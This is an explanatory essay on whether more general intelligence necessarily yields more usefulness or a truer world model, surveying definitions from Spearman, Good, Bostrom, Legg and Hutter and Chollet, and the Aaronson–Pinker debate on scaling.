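# Does Greater General Intelligence Always Bring Greater Usefulness or a Truer Picture of the World?

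## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define it in roughly those words and add that it comes in degrees, since even a very simple system can achieve some goal in some environment, and no finite system can achieve every goal in every environment. People who discuss AI often also assume that a machine with more of this ability will be more useful and have a truer and fuller picture of the world.

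The assumption that greater general intelligence always brings greater usefulness and a truer picture of the world combines three claims. The breadth claim is that a more intelligent system can do more kinds of things. The utility claim is that using it brings better results for some stated person or goal. The model claim is that it represents the world more completely, meaning it holds information that could be used to predict more of what its surroundings will do. Breadth, usefulness and a more complete model don't always occur together. A pocket calculator is useful but has no breadth, and a well-read person can understand a great deal but get very little done.

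The word "necessarily" also makes this a claim about every case rather than a tendency. Suppose systems that scored higher on some measure of intelligence were more useful in nine comparisons out of ten. That would be good evidence of a tendency, and might be all a buyer needs, but the one exception would refute the claim that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater usefulness. Even without exceptions, comparisons alone could not prove that claim. A proof would have to derive usefulness from the meaning of "intelligent" or from a theorem about agents and their environments, and whether it worked would depend on the definition it started from.

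Intelligence has no agreed definition. The AI researcher François Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that when two psychologists asked some two dozen prominent colleagues to define it in 1986, the answers diverged. Arguments about AI mostly rely on a handful of meanings, and which of the three claims are true depends on the meaning used.

### The psychologists' g

The oldest technical meaning comes from mental testing. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, reasoning or spatial puzzles, tend to do well on the others. The statistical factor g, short for "general intelligence", captures how far people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Psychologists can estimate g from an IQ test because the test samples a range of abilities. Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Universal Intelligence* that IQ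 scores are stable over time and predict academic performance and success in other mentally demanding pursuits. Raymond Cattell later refined the theory by separating fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up.

There is real evidence connecting g with results for people, but g describes differences among people. Testers scale IQ against a human population with an average of 100, so we can learn little from it about a machine that may be millions of times faster than any person at one subtest and hopeless at the next. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends g as a measure of human differences, made this point in a comment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared g to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars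 with stronger engines tend to have better suspension too, so an overall rating makes sense, but it does not explain how an engine works. He also noted that decades ago a few lines of code could outdo any human at recalling digits, and programs could beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary tests, but none of this helped anyone drive a car or cure cancer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to language models, which already score above the human average on IQ tests. We can't assume that skill at test puzzles goes along with wider competence in a system built quite differently from humans, even though it may do so in humans.

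Even in people, g is also not evidence of unlimited breadth. Chollet asks the reader to imagine giving many people a set of athletic tests, such as a sprint, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws. The results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a "physical g" from them. This would be a good measure of fitness, but even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus.

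### Machines that outdo people

A different tradition defines high intelligence by comparison with human achievement. In the classic version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could presumably design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

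Good's definition implies that the machine is better than anyone at design, because design is one of the activities in which it surpasses everyone. The definition does not imply that anybody benefits. That depends on whether somebody builds what the machine designs, on the materials and time this takes, and on whether the designs are for something people want. Good thought the benefit would be enormous (he opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early), but that is a separate claim, which the definition does not support.

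The philosopher Nick Bostrom also includes breadth in his definition of "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outstrips even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Most later writers cite the version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A system that was superhuman at mathematics but helpless at everything else would not qualify, so superintelligences are broad by definition and not as an empirical finding.

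Sometimes the definition of intelligence also includes usefulness. In his contribution to Edge's essay collection *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom repeated Good's line about the last invention, reasoning that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are. The inference is valid, but under this definition one can't call a system superintelligent because of, say, its test scores and then predict that it will invent things, because one would have to know about the inventing first. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, criticizes him for defining superintelligence as outperforming people without defining intelligence itself, which leaves open what is supposed to produce the performance.

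*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom did. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outdo them and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The paper thus compares superintelligence with organizations such as companies and the scientific community. Bostrom had excluded these from his definition on the ground that they are not intellects and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

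The utility claim depends partly on which standard of intelligence is used. Organizations already do most of the difficult work, so a machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest individual might add little to what a large laboratory or company can do. A machine that meets the DeepMind standard would add a lot, at least where thinking is the bottleneck, though the DeepMind report describes it as neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

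### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on people. They collected ten definitions by psychologists and picked out their common elements: an individual, surroundings it does not fully know in advance, and success at some goal. They condensed these to "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part mathematically.

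In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward stands in for the goal. In an environment that amounts to a game, for instance, winning might bring reward, and the agent has to find out for itself what brings it. The universal intelligence of an agent π, which they write as the Greek capital upsilon, is then

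Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in the set E.

- The agent π is any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. It may be a program or a human pressing buttons.
- E contains every environment whose behaviour, including its element of chance, a computer program could specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, averaging over chance.
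- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, since a short loop prints it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

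There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and the unequal weights allow one agent to score higher than another. The No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet discusses, implies that any two problem-solving procedures do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Legg and Hutter avoid this by giving simpler environments more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that a test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though a polynomial passes through those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

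If this is what intelligence means, then "more intelligence, more goals achieved" is almost true by definition. But the definition averages over environments, so a more intelligent agent can still achieve less in some of them. The invented expected rewards below illustrate this for two agents in just three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
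| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Agent A is the more intelligent of the two. Anyone whose problem happens to be the most complex environment should nevertheless hire agent B.

Legg and Hutter give an example that doesn't rely on made-up numbers. They compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations. The crude program earns at least a little reward in a vast number of environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess, so the crude program has the higher universal intelligence. A person who wants to win a chess match still needs Deep Blue and would be much worse off with the more intelligent program.

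The same holds even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that has the highest possible universal intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, under the simplicity weighting, but does not get the highest reward in every one of them. They allow that a more specialized algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. Restricting the set of worlds would require strong assumptions about which worlds matter.

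A more intelligent agent can also do worse through bad luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has worked this out and says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence consists in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whether or not those actions succeed.

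V measures the agent's success by the reward it receives. This reflects practical utility for a human user only if the reward tracks what that user wants, which the formula does not specify.

Finally, nobody can compute the universal intelligence (Υ) of an actual system, because Υ depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, observe that this makes a practical test hard to build.

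### Efficiency at learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance on tasks, because developers can raise performance without making a system more intelligent. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or give it unlimited practice data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each, and handles any new situation by retrieving the response to the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table will master the game but contain nothing that helps with any other game.

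Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the test situations differ from the practice ones. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. Intelligence in this sense resembles fluid intelligence, and skill resembles crystallized intelligence. In Chollet's formal set-up, the intelligent system produces a fixed "skill program", which takes the final test in its place. He writes that the finished program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written down a proof.

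Under this definition, the utility claim becomes empirical. Someone who wants good chess moves can get them from a frozen program and doesn't need to care how efficiently it learned, if it learned at all. A fast learner that has seen little data may for years be less useful than a slow one that has read most of the internet. Scores don't necessarily show how efficient a system is. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzle benchmark Chollet built to accompany his definition, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. Efficient learning should still matter a good deal where the task is new or keeps changing, since nobody can store answers for situations that have yet to arise.

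In Chollet's mathematics, the evaluator explicitly assigns a value to each level of skill at each task. Chollet calls the choice of which tasks to value entirely subjective, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute scale. He also assumes that more skill at a given task always has more value. That assumption is harmless when designing a benchmark but doubtful as a claim about the world, since a more skilled forger can do more harm.

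Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and his critics agree that it isn't. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a benchmark made up of one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

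### What follows by definition

Suppose a forecaster predicts that next year's AI system will be more intelligent and therefore more useful. If "intelligent" has Legg and Hutter's meaning, or Good's, the step from intelligence to usefulness needs little support, except where average results differ from particular ones or what the agent achieves differs from what a person values. But the forecaster must then show that the system will be more intelligent in that sense, and the only direct way to find out is to see what it achieves. If "intelligent" refers instead to test scores, learning efficiency, or a mechanism such as faster processing or a larger memory, the forecaster can measure it in advance but needs separate evidence that it will make the system more useful.

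It is a mistake to measure intelligence under one definition and then draw a conclusion that follows only from another. For example, someone might reason that a system is highly intelligent because it did very well on a reasoning test, and that it will therefore achieve more goals, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. In this argument, "intelligent" first means good at reasoning tests and then means able to achieve goals.

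Whether a more intelligent system also has greater breadth depends on the definition. Bostrom's definition guarantees breadth. An agent's Υ, however, can rise because it does better in environments it could already handle, without taking on any new kind of task. In Chollet's scheme, the evaluator fixes the range of tasks before measuring, so a system may become more intelligent without that range widening. And if there is no single scale of intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, then for many pairs of systems there is no definite answer to which is more intelligent.

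### Complete, accurate and sufficient models

Definitions give less support to the model claim. Good's and Bostrom's do imply some superiority in understanding, because understanding is one of the activities at which such a system would outperform people. But an understanding better than people's could still be far from complete. Legg and Hutter's formula for Υ measures only what an agent achieves, and they place no restriction on how the agent works internally.

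A world model is complete if it leaves nothing out, and accurate if what it contains is right. For example, a tide table is accurate but covers very little, and a child's globe covers the whole Earth but gets much of it wrong. A model is sufficient for a purpose if it contains enough information to identify the best action for that purpose, even if it leaves out everything else.

Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game shows that a more accurate picture of the world can bring no extra reward. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always says "one" makes 50 cents a round on average, and nobody with only past results to go on can do better. If both coins have the same bias, "two" becomes the best guess only when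 the chance of heads is above two thirds, and "zero" only when it is below one third. A player who knows which of the three ranges the bias falls in will therefore earn as much as one who knows it to ten decimal places.

A more complete model is more useful, though, when the added information changes which action is best. A player who could measure the spin and speed of each coin in the air, and knew enough physics to work out how it would land, would win every round and double the takings. Knowing the year each coin was minted would add nothing to the player's winnings.

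Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, an environment with a complicated structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that understands none of it does as well as one that understands all of it. They also make the general point that an incorrect hypothesis that misses much of the environment may still be optimal, provided the parts it misses don't affect reward. Which parts affect reward depends on the goal. A player who will only ever bet on heads needs to know roughly one thing about the coins, but a player who may later have to repair the machine that tosses them needs to know much more.

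## The case that more general intelligence widens what a system can do

The best-known concrete argument for the breadth claim comes from Aaronson (2022), who admitted in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and offered an example instead. His example is a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about one year and about ten years, and a thousandth of ten years is under four days.) After running for a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking in peak mental condition.

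One way to build such a program would be to simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody has the data to do this, and Aaronson doesn't expect AI to develop that way, but he uses the example to argue that such a program is possible. If thinking is a kind of computation, as he assumes, then a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's thinking, and a faster computer could do it faster. Whether anyone will ever build such a program is then an engineering question, and he allowed that AI might so far have covered only a hundred-thousandth of one per cent of the distance.

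A fast Einstein mostly does the same kinds of thing sooner, but speed can also widen what he can do, because people die and projects have deadlines. Einstein could never finish a proof that would take him 300 years, but the program would finish it in under four months. Aaronson then added fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves and one another. Their power over the physical world would still be limited, but he thought they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth and leave people little intellectual work except to understand and carry out their ideas. Most of this breadth comes from combining different minds, and only some from making any one of them faster.

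### Can speed replace insight?

Pinker, who doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea, objected on mathematical grounds that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through all of them soon becomes hopeless, even at a thousand times the speed. If specifying a theory takes 100 bits, or yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 candidates, and a machine that checks a billion every second needs about 40 trillion years to check them all. A machine a thousand times faster needs 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. In the same time, the faster machine can search theories only about ten bits longer, because 1,000 is about 2^10. Pinker concluded that science depends on looking in the tiny region where true theories are likely to lie, which takes quality of thought as well as speed.

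Aaronson answered that his example already included the quality. The simulated Einstein has whatever shortcuts the real one had, and also runs faster. In the 100-bit example, a hunch that ruled out all but a billion candidates would cut the search to one second, even on the slower machine. Aaronson could have imagined a machine with better hunches than Einstein's, but he didn't want to assume anything that might turn out to be impossible.

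Aaronson's reply answers the objection as Pinker put it, but it doesn't settle how much Einstein would achieve in a thousand years. Pinker pointed out that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. He did less well in quantum physics, and he proposed a world government as the answer to the threat of nuclear war. A faster Einstein would have the same weaknesses. Aaronson conceded that a millennium might yield little more than the historical Einstein produced, though he called this a radical position that nobody should hold by default. It seems less radical given that the real Einstein spent decades on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics.

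The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related doubt in a comment on Aaronson's post. He imagined a mediocre scientist from 1910, who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution, sped up a thousandfold. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Yet Einstein was surely not a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and might have done no better on an IQ test. Davis accepted that a faster Einstein might have reached general relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would have followed.

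His example is a good reason not to treat thinking time and talent as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the program would outdo people, because a system that produced both theories of relativity in a week would do something no person can. Not every discovery has to wait for slow experiments, which was another of Pinker's worries. A second commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that special relativity needed only Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism. Physicists had both by 1862, so a fast enough thinker might have found the theory 43 years earlier.

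The thought experiment does assume the hardest part, a machine with Einstein's talent. Genewein and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 proposed nearly the same scenario as a test of whether a real system could arrive at general relativity with the information Einstein had. He thought the answer at the time was clearly no, and that something was still missing.

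Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, hypothesizes an "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but can't discover new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a present-day model trained on just as much text, but with no science from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. The hypothesis remains open, and the example is another thought experiment rather than a result. If the hypothesis is right, running such a model faster would produce more answers that use existing concepts, but few new concepts.

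### Why the human brain need not be the limit

A month after the first exchange, Aaronson added an argument from evolution. Pinker had compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no physiology would produce. Aaronson replied that the human brain is a poor guide to what is physically possible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy budget all limited its size. Natural selection also didn't favour a talent for algebraic number theory, because it didn't help our ancestors survive. A computer can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as its owner will pay for.

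Aaronson made this argument in a few sentences and cited no biology, but it depends on very little. As long as human brains stopped growing for some reason other than a lack of further benefit, the size they reached is no evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. The argument doesn't show how high the ceiling is, if there is one, or how much more able a larger mind would be. A brain twice the size might have been only slightly better at the things that matter.

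Some of the limits may even have helped. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people build deep internal models of the world and of one another because they can think far more than they can say or hear, and so have to plan and communicate with very few words. He argues that a machine that can exchange data at enormous speed doesn't have this constraint and may never form comparable abstractions. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

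Aaronson also defended the idea that one machine could have many unrelated abilities. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would expect a single "superpower" to enable all of these, when even one would be very hard to achieve. These doubts would have been sound advice to engineers, since the work took about a century, but wrong as an argument that no such device could exist. The general-purpose computer shows that one mechanism can sometimes serve many purposes, although people still had to write a separate program for each.

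### What a computer adds to a mind

The fullest recent statement of the case is the report by Genewein and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised. It starts from the fact that a digital system, unlike a brain, consists of code and data that any sufficiently powerful computer can run. This gives the system several advantages, all of which grow as computers improve. It can take in several books in seconds. More hardware lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can also move to a better computer. Its operators can copy it exactly, including its memories, and pause or restore the copies at any time. The copies can share recordings of their experience, and if they are similar enough, they can also pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings.

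Copying and sharing add the most breadth. A doctor who wants to become a lawyer must retrain for years, and so must the next one. A digital system could specialize by replaying many lifetimes of recorded or simulated experience, and its operators could then run as many copies as they needed. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if no single system became much smarter than a person, millions of them might form organizations that outperform human ones. They don't claim to know which tasks would benefit. Human teams gain a lot from combining people with different skills, and it is unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from working together.

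The report places Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, at the top of the scale of universal intelligence. AIXI starts with every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. It uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses that remain. It explores when learning something is likely to increase later reward, and stops when it isn't. AIXI uses this one procedure for every computable task, with no separate part for chess or chemistry, so the idea of a fully general learner is not contradictory.

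Nobody can run AIXI, because it isn't computable. Some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but the straightforward ones need rapidly growing resources for each equal step in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think that current methods may be a practical way to move toward AIXI, since training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited form of the prediction at AIXI's core. They describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. In the theory, the scale of intelligence continues well above human level, but this doesn't imply that present methods will reach those levels.

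Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly computing power could carry systems up the scale by multiplying three trends. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computation a year later. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and use as the annual growth factor for "effective compute", the computation available adjusted for better algorithms. A decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that can be run today, it would then be possible to run more copies than there are people. Each of the three factors is uncertain, so their product is even more uncertain, and a decade is a long time for any such trend to last.

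Ten times the computation also doesn't mean ten times the intelligence. In his comment on the 2022 exchange, the computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that graphs of ability against model size nearly always put size on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. A model ten times larger is usually somewhat better, and Barak estimated that a model 100 times larger would cost 10,000 times as much to train. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in effective compute might bring only linear gains in ability, exponential gains, or something in between.

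They partly agree with Pinker about search. They write that giving more computation to brute-force search fails in practically every realistic domain, including chess. The large gains have come from better ways of choosing where to look. But a system can learn these methods, store what it has learned and reuse it, so the need for shortcuts doesn't make computation useless.

Cheaper computation would widen what people can do with AI even if the systems became no more intelligent. Leaving out growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload should fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Their examples of expensive AI work today include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding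 and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. After such a fall in price, a small charity could commission projects like these.

The same growth could offset the tendency of research to become harder. The report cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Finding and training that many people took decades. If an AI system could do the same intellectual work, tenfold annual growth would allow 18 times as many copies to run at the same cost after a little over a year. This calculation covers only the intellectual work, and the copies would still have to run experiments.

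Genewein and colleagues also explain why even a superintelligence could not know or do everything. No signal travels faster than light, and computation uses energy. Measurements have finite precision, building things takes time, and some mathematical problems have no procedure that solves every case. Playing provably perfect chess would mean searching a tree of possible games too large for any foreseeable computer.

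Limits like these rule out less than they seem to, because an imperfect method is often good enough. Chess programs, for example, already beat every human without playing perfectly. Nobody can deduce from the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate, and the report does not claim that it could. Skeptics therefore need to answer a fairly modest claim, that more intelligence would probably make many new abilities possible, though nobody can yet list them.

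### Small improvements over many steps

A separate argument is that even small gains in ability can open up much longer tasks. Suppose that a task consists of a series of steps, and a system gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. The system completes a task half the time when the number of steps H satisfies p^H = 1/2, and therefore

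H = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

The approximation works when p is close to 1.

| Success rate at each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

Systems that score almost equally well on single steps could differ a hundredfold in the length of task they can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this kind of calculation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To double the task length, a system must halve its errors per step, and the rarer errors become, the less each halving adds to its score on a short test. Measured task lengths could therefore keep doubling while short-test scores hardly moved.

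The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for illustration, then test how language models behave. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model had all the knowledge it needed and never had to plan, any failure had to come from carrying out the instructions.

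Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn the best model in the first experiment, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no additional knowledge. This supports the idea that scaling makes models more reliable as well as more knowledgeable.

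The assumption of independent errors was wrong. Accuracy at each turn fell as the run went on, and Sinha and colleagues designed a second experiment to find out why. They varied the share of mistakes in the record of earlier answers, which the model reads before giving the next one. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, because it continued the pattern of errors. Very large models did well with a long record that was entirely correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. For these systems, the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks if it uses the success rate from the first step.

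Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could perform in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written-out reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six. Among the reasoning models available in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

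Under the formula's assumptions, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps (a 99.99% success rate per step), and Claude-4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900 (99.95%). That difference would be too small to see on most tests, yet GPT-5 could complete five times as many steps.

This is good evidence that reliability compounds, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a spreadsheet would beat every model in the study at keeping a running total. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there may be several correct plans and some steps are much harder than others. Noticing and undoing mistakes could also matter more than avoiding them. A programmer whose code fails a test can fix it and carry on, so a fairly high error rate may do little harm, but someone who sends money to the wrong account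 may not be able to get it back.

Calling the gains small is also misleading. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score but eliminates nine out of ten errors, which may take much more computation. If halving the error rate always took ten times as much computation, the length of task a system could complete would double with each tenfold increase, so the returns to computation would still diminish.

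### How fast value grows

Longer and more varied tasks are not necessarily worth proportionately more, but Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much stronger claim about their value. He wrote in *Three Observations* that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

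The claim has no definite meaning without a unit of intelligence. If the unit is one halving of the error rate, for example, the step formula makes task length grow exponentially with intelligence. If the unit is one percentage point of accuracy, the same formula makes task length grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the system is the same. Altman's first observation, as the technology news site eWeek reports it, is that a model's intelligence goes with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This provides a possible unit, and one more unit of intelligence might then take ten times the resources of the last.

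On this reading, the claim about value concerns returns on spending. If value also rises tenfold with each unit of intelligence, a dollar buys as much value as before. If value only doubles, it still grows exponentially, but each step returns a fifth as much per dollar as the one before. Under super-exponential growth, the multiplier itself keeps rising, so eventually each round of spending returns more per dollar than the last. That would justify Altman's conclusion about investment, while ordinary exponential growth might not.

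In the third observation of *Three Observations*, Altman moves straight from this claim to its consequence for investors, and he runs a company that depends on their investment. He supports his second observation with figures, saying that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that people use more of it as it gets cheaper. That is a reason to expect AI to become more valuable, but the added value would come from the same intelligence costing less, not from greater intelligence.

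Compounding reliability gives the third observation some support, but not enough. In the example where ten times the computation halves the error rate, task length only doubles, so that doubling would have to make the system at least ten times as valuable for investment to keep paying as well as before. This could happen at certain thresholds. A firm still needs a bookkeeper if a program does nine tenths of its bookkeeping, but not if the program does all of it, so automating the last tenth may be worth more than automating the first nine. Once the program can do all the bookkeeping, however, making it more intelligent adds little to the value of the books. Super-exponential growth would require a continuing series of new thresholds, each worth far more than the one before. Altman would need evidence about what people will pay for, as well as what models can do, to show that this happens.

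## The case that intelligence is not one thing that can be scaled

Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" implies that intelligence is a quantity that can go up in equal steps. Several critics of AI forecasts reject this idea. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks intelligence consists of many mechanisms, each good for particular goals. Researchers including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, argue that even people are specialists, so "general intelligence" is the wrong goal. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that minds differ along many dimensions and can't excel on all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that combining a system's abilities into one score requires arbitrary choices.

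A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone could agree that no single score exists and still expect machines to overtake people at everything.

### A mechanism for each goal

In the 2022 exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He found most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't define "smarter", and a power to solve any problem is mystical. He thought g couldn't provide a better description because it isn't a mechanism.

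Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", so it depends on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. The goals have to come from outside the system, and no physical system contains information about every law that governs its surroundings. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected better and better gadgets, but not an algorithm that does everything. For example, an engineer would try to build the best possible self-driving car, whether or not it could also look after a baby.

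This definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, although they also add up an agent's success over all environments. The definition makes success relative to a goal without implying that each goal needs its own mechanism. A coach who understands basketball well enough to win could also lose on purpose, and could probably adjust to college rules in an afternoon. The definition doesn't settle how much different tasks have in common, which is an empirical question.

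Pinker makes a similar point by comparing superintelligence to Superman's powers. Machines can fly and see with X-rays, but each ability uses its own technology. Steroids make athletes faster and stronger, but nobody could become Superman by taking more of them. Sandro, a commenter on Aaronson's second post, replied that the human body limits what steroids can do, while engineers have already built machines with superhuman strength by other means.

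The general-purpose computer, which Aaronson raised in his reply, shows that unrelated abilities can share a mechanism, but it doesn't prove that intelligence works the same way. Pinker warned that imagination misleads people in both directions. Astronauts did reach the Moon, but nobody sells the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, because they would be very hard to build and not much use. He added that even driving, which has a simple goal and only a few controls, remained unsolved despite huge investment, and that the progress had come from engineers working specifically on driving.

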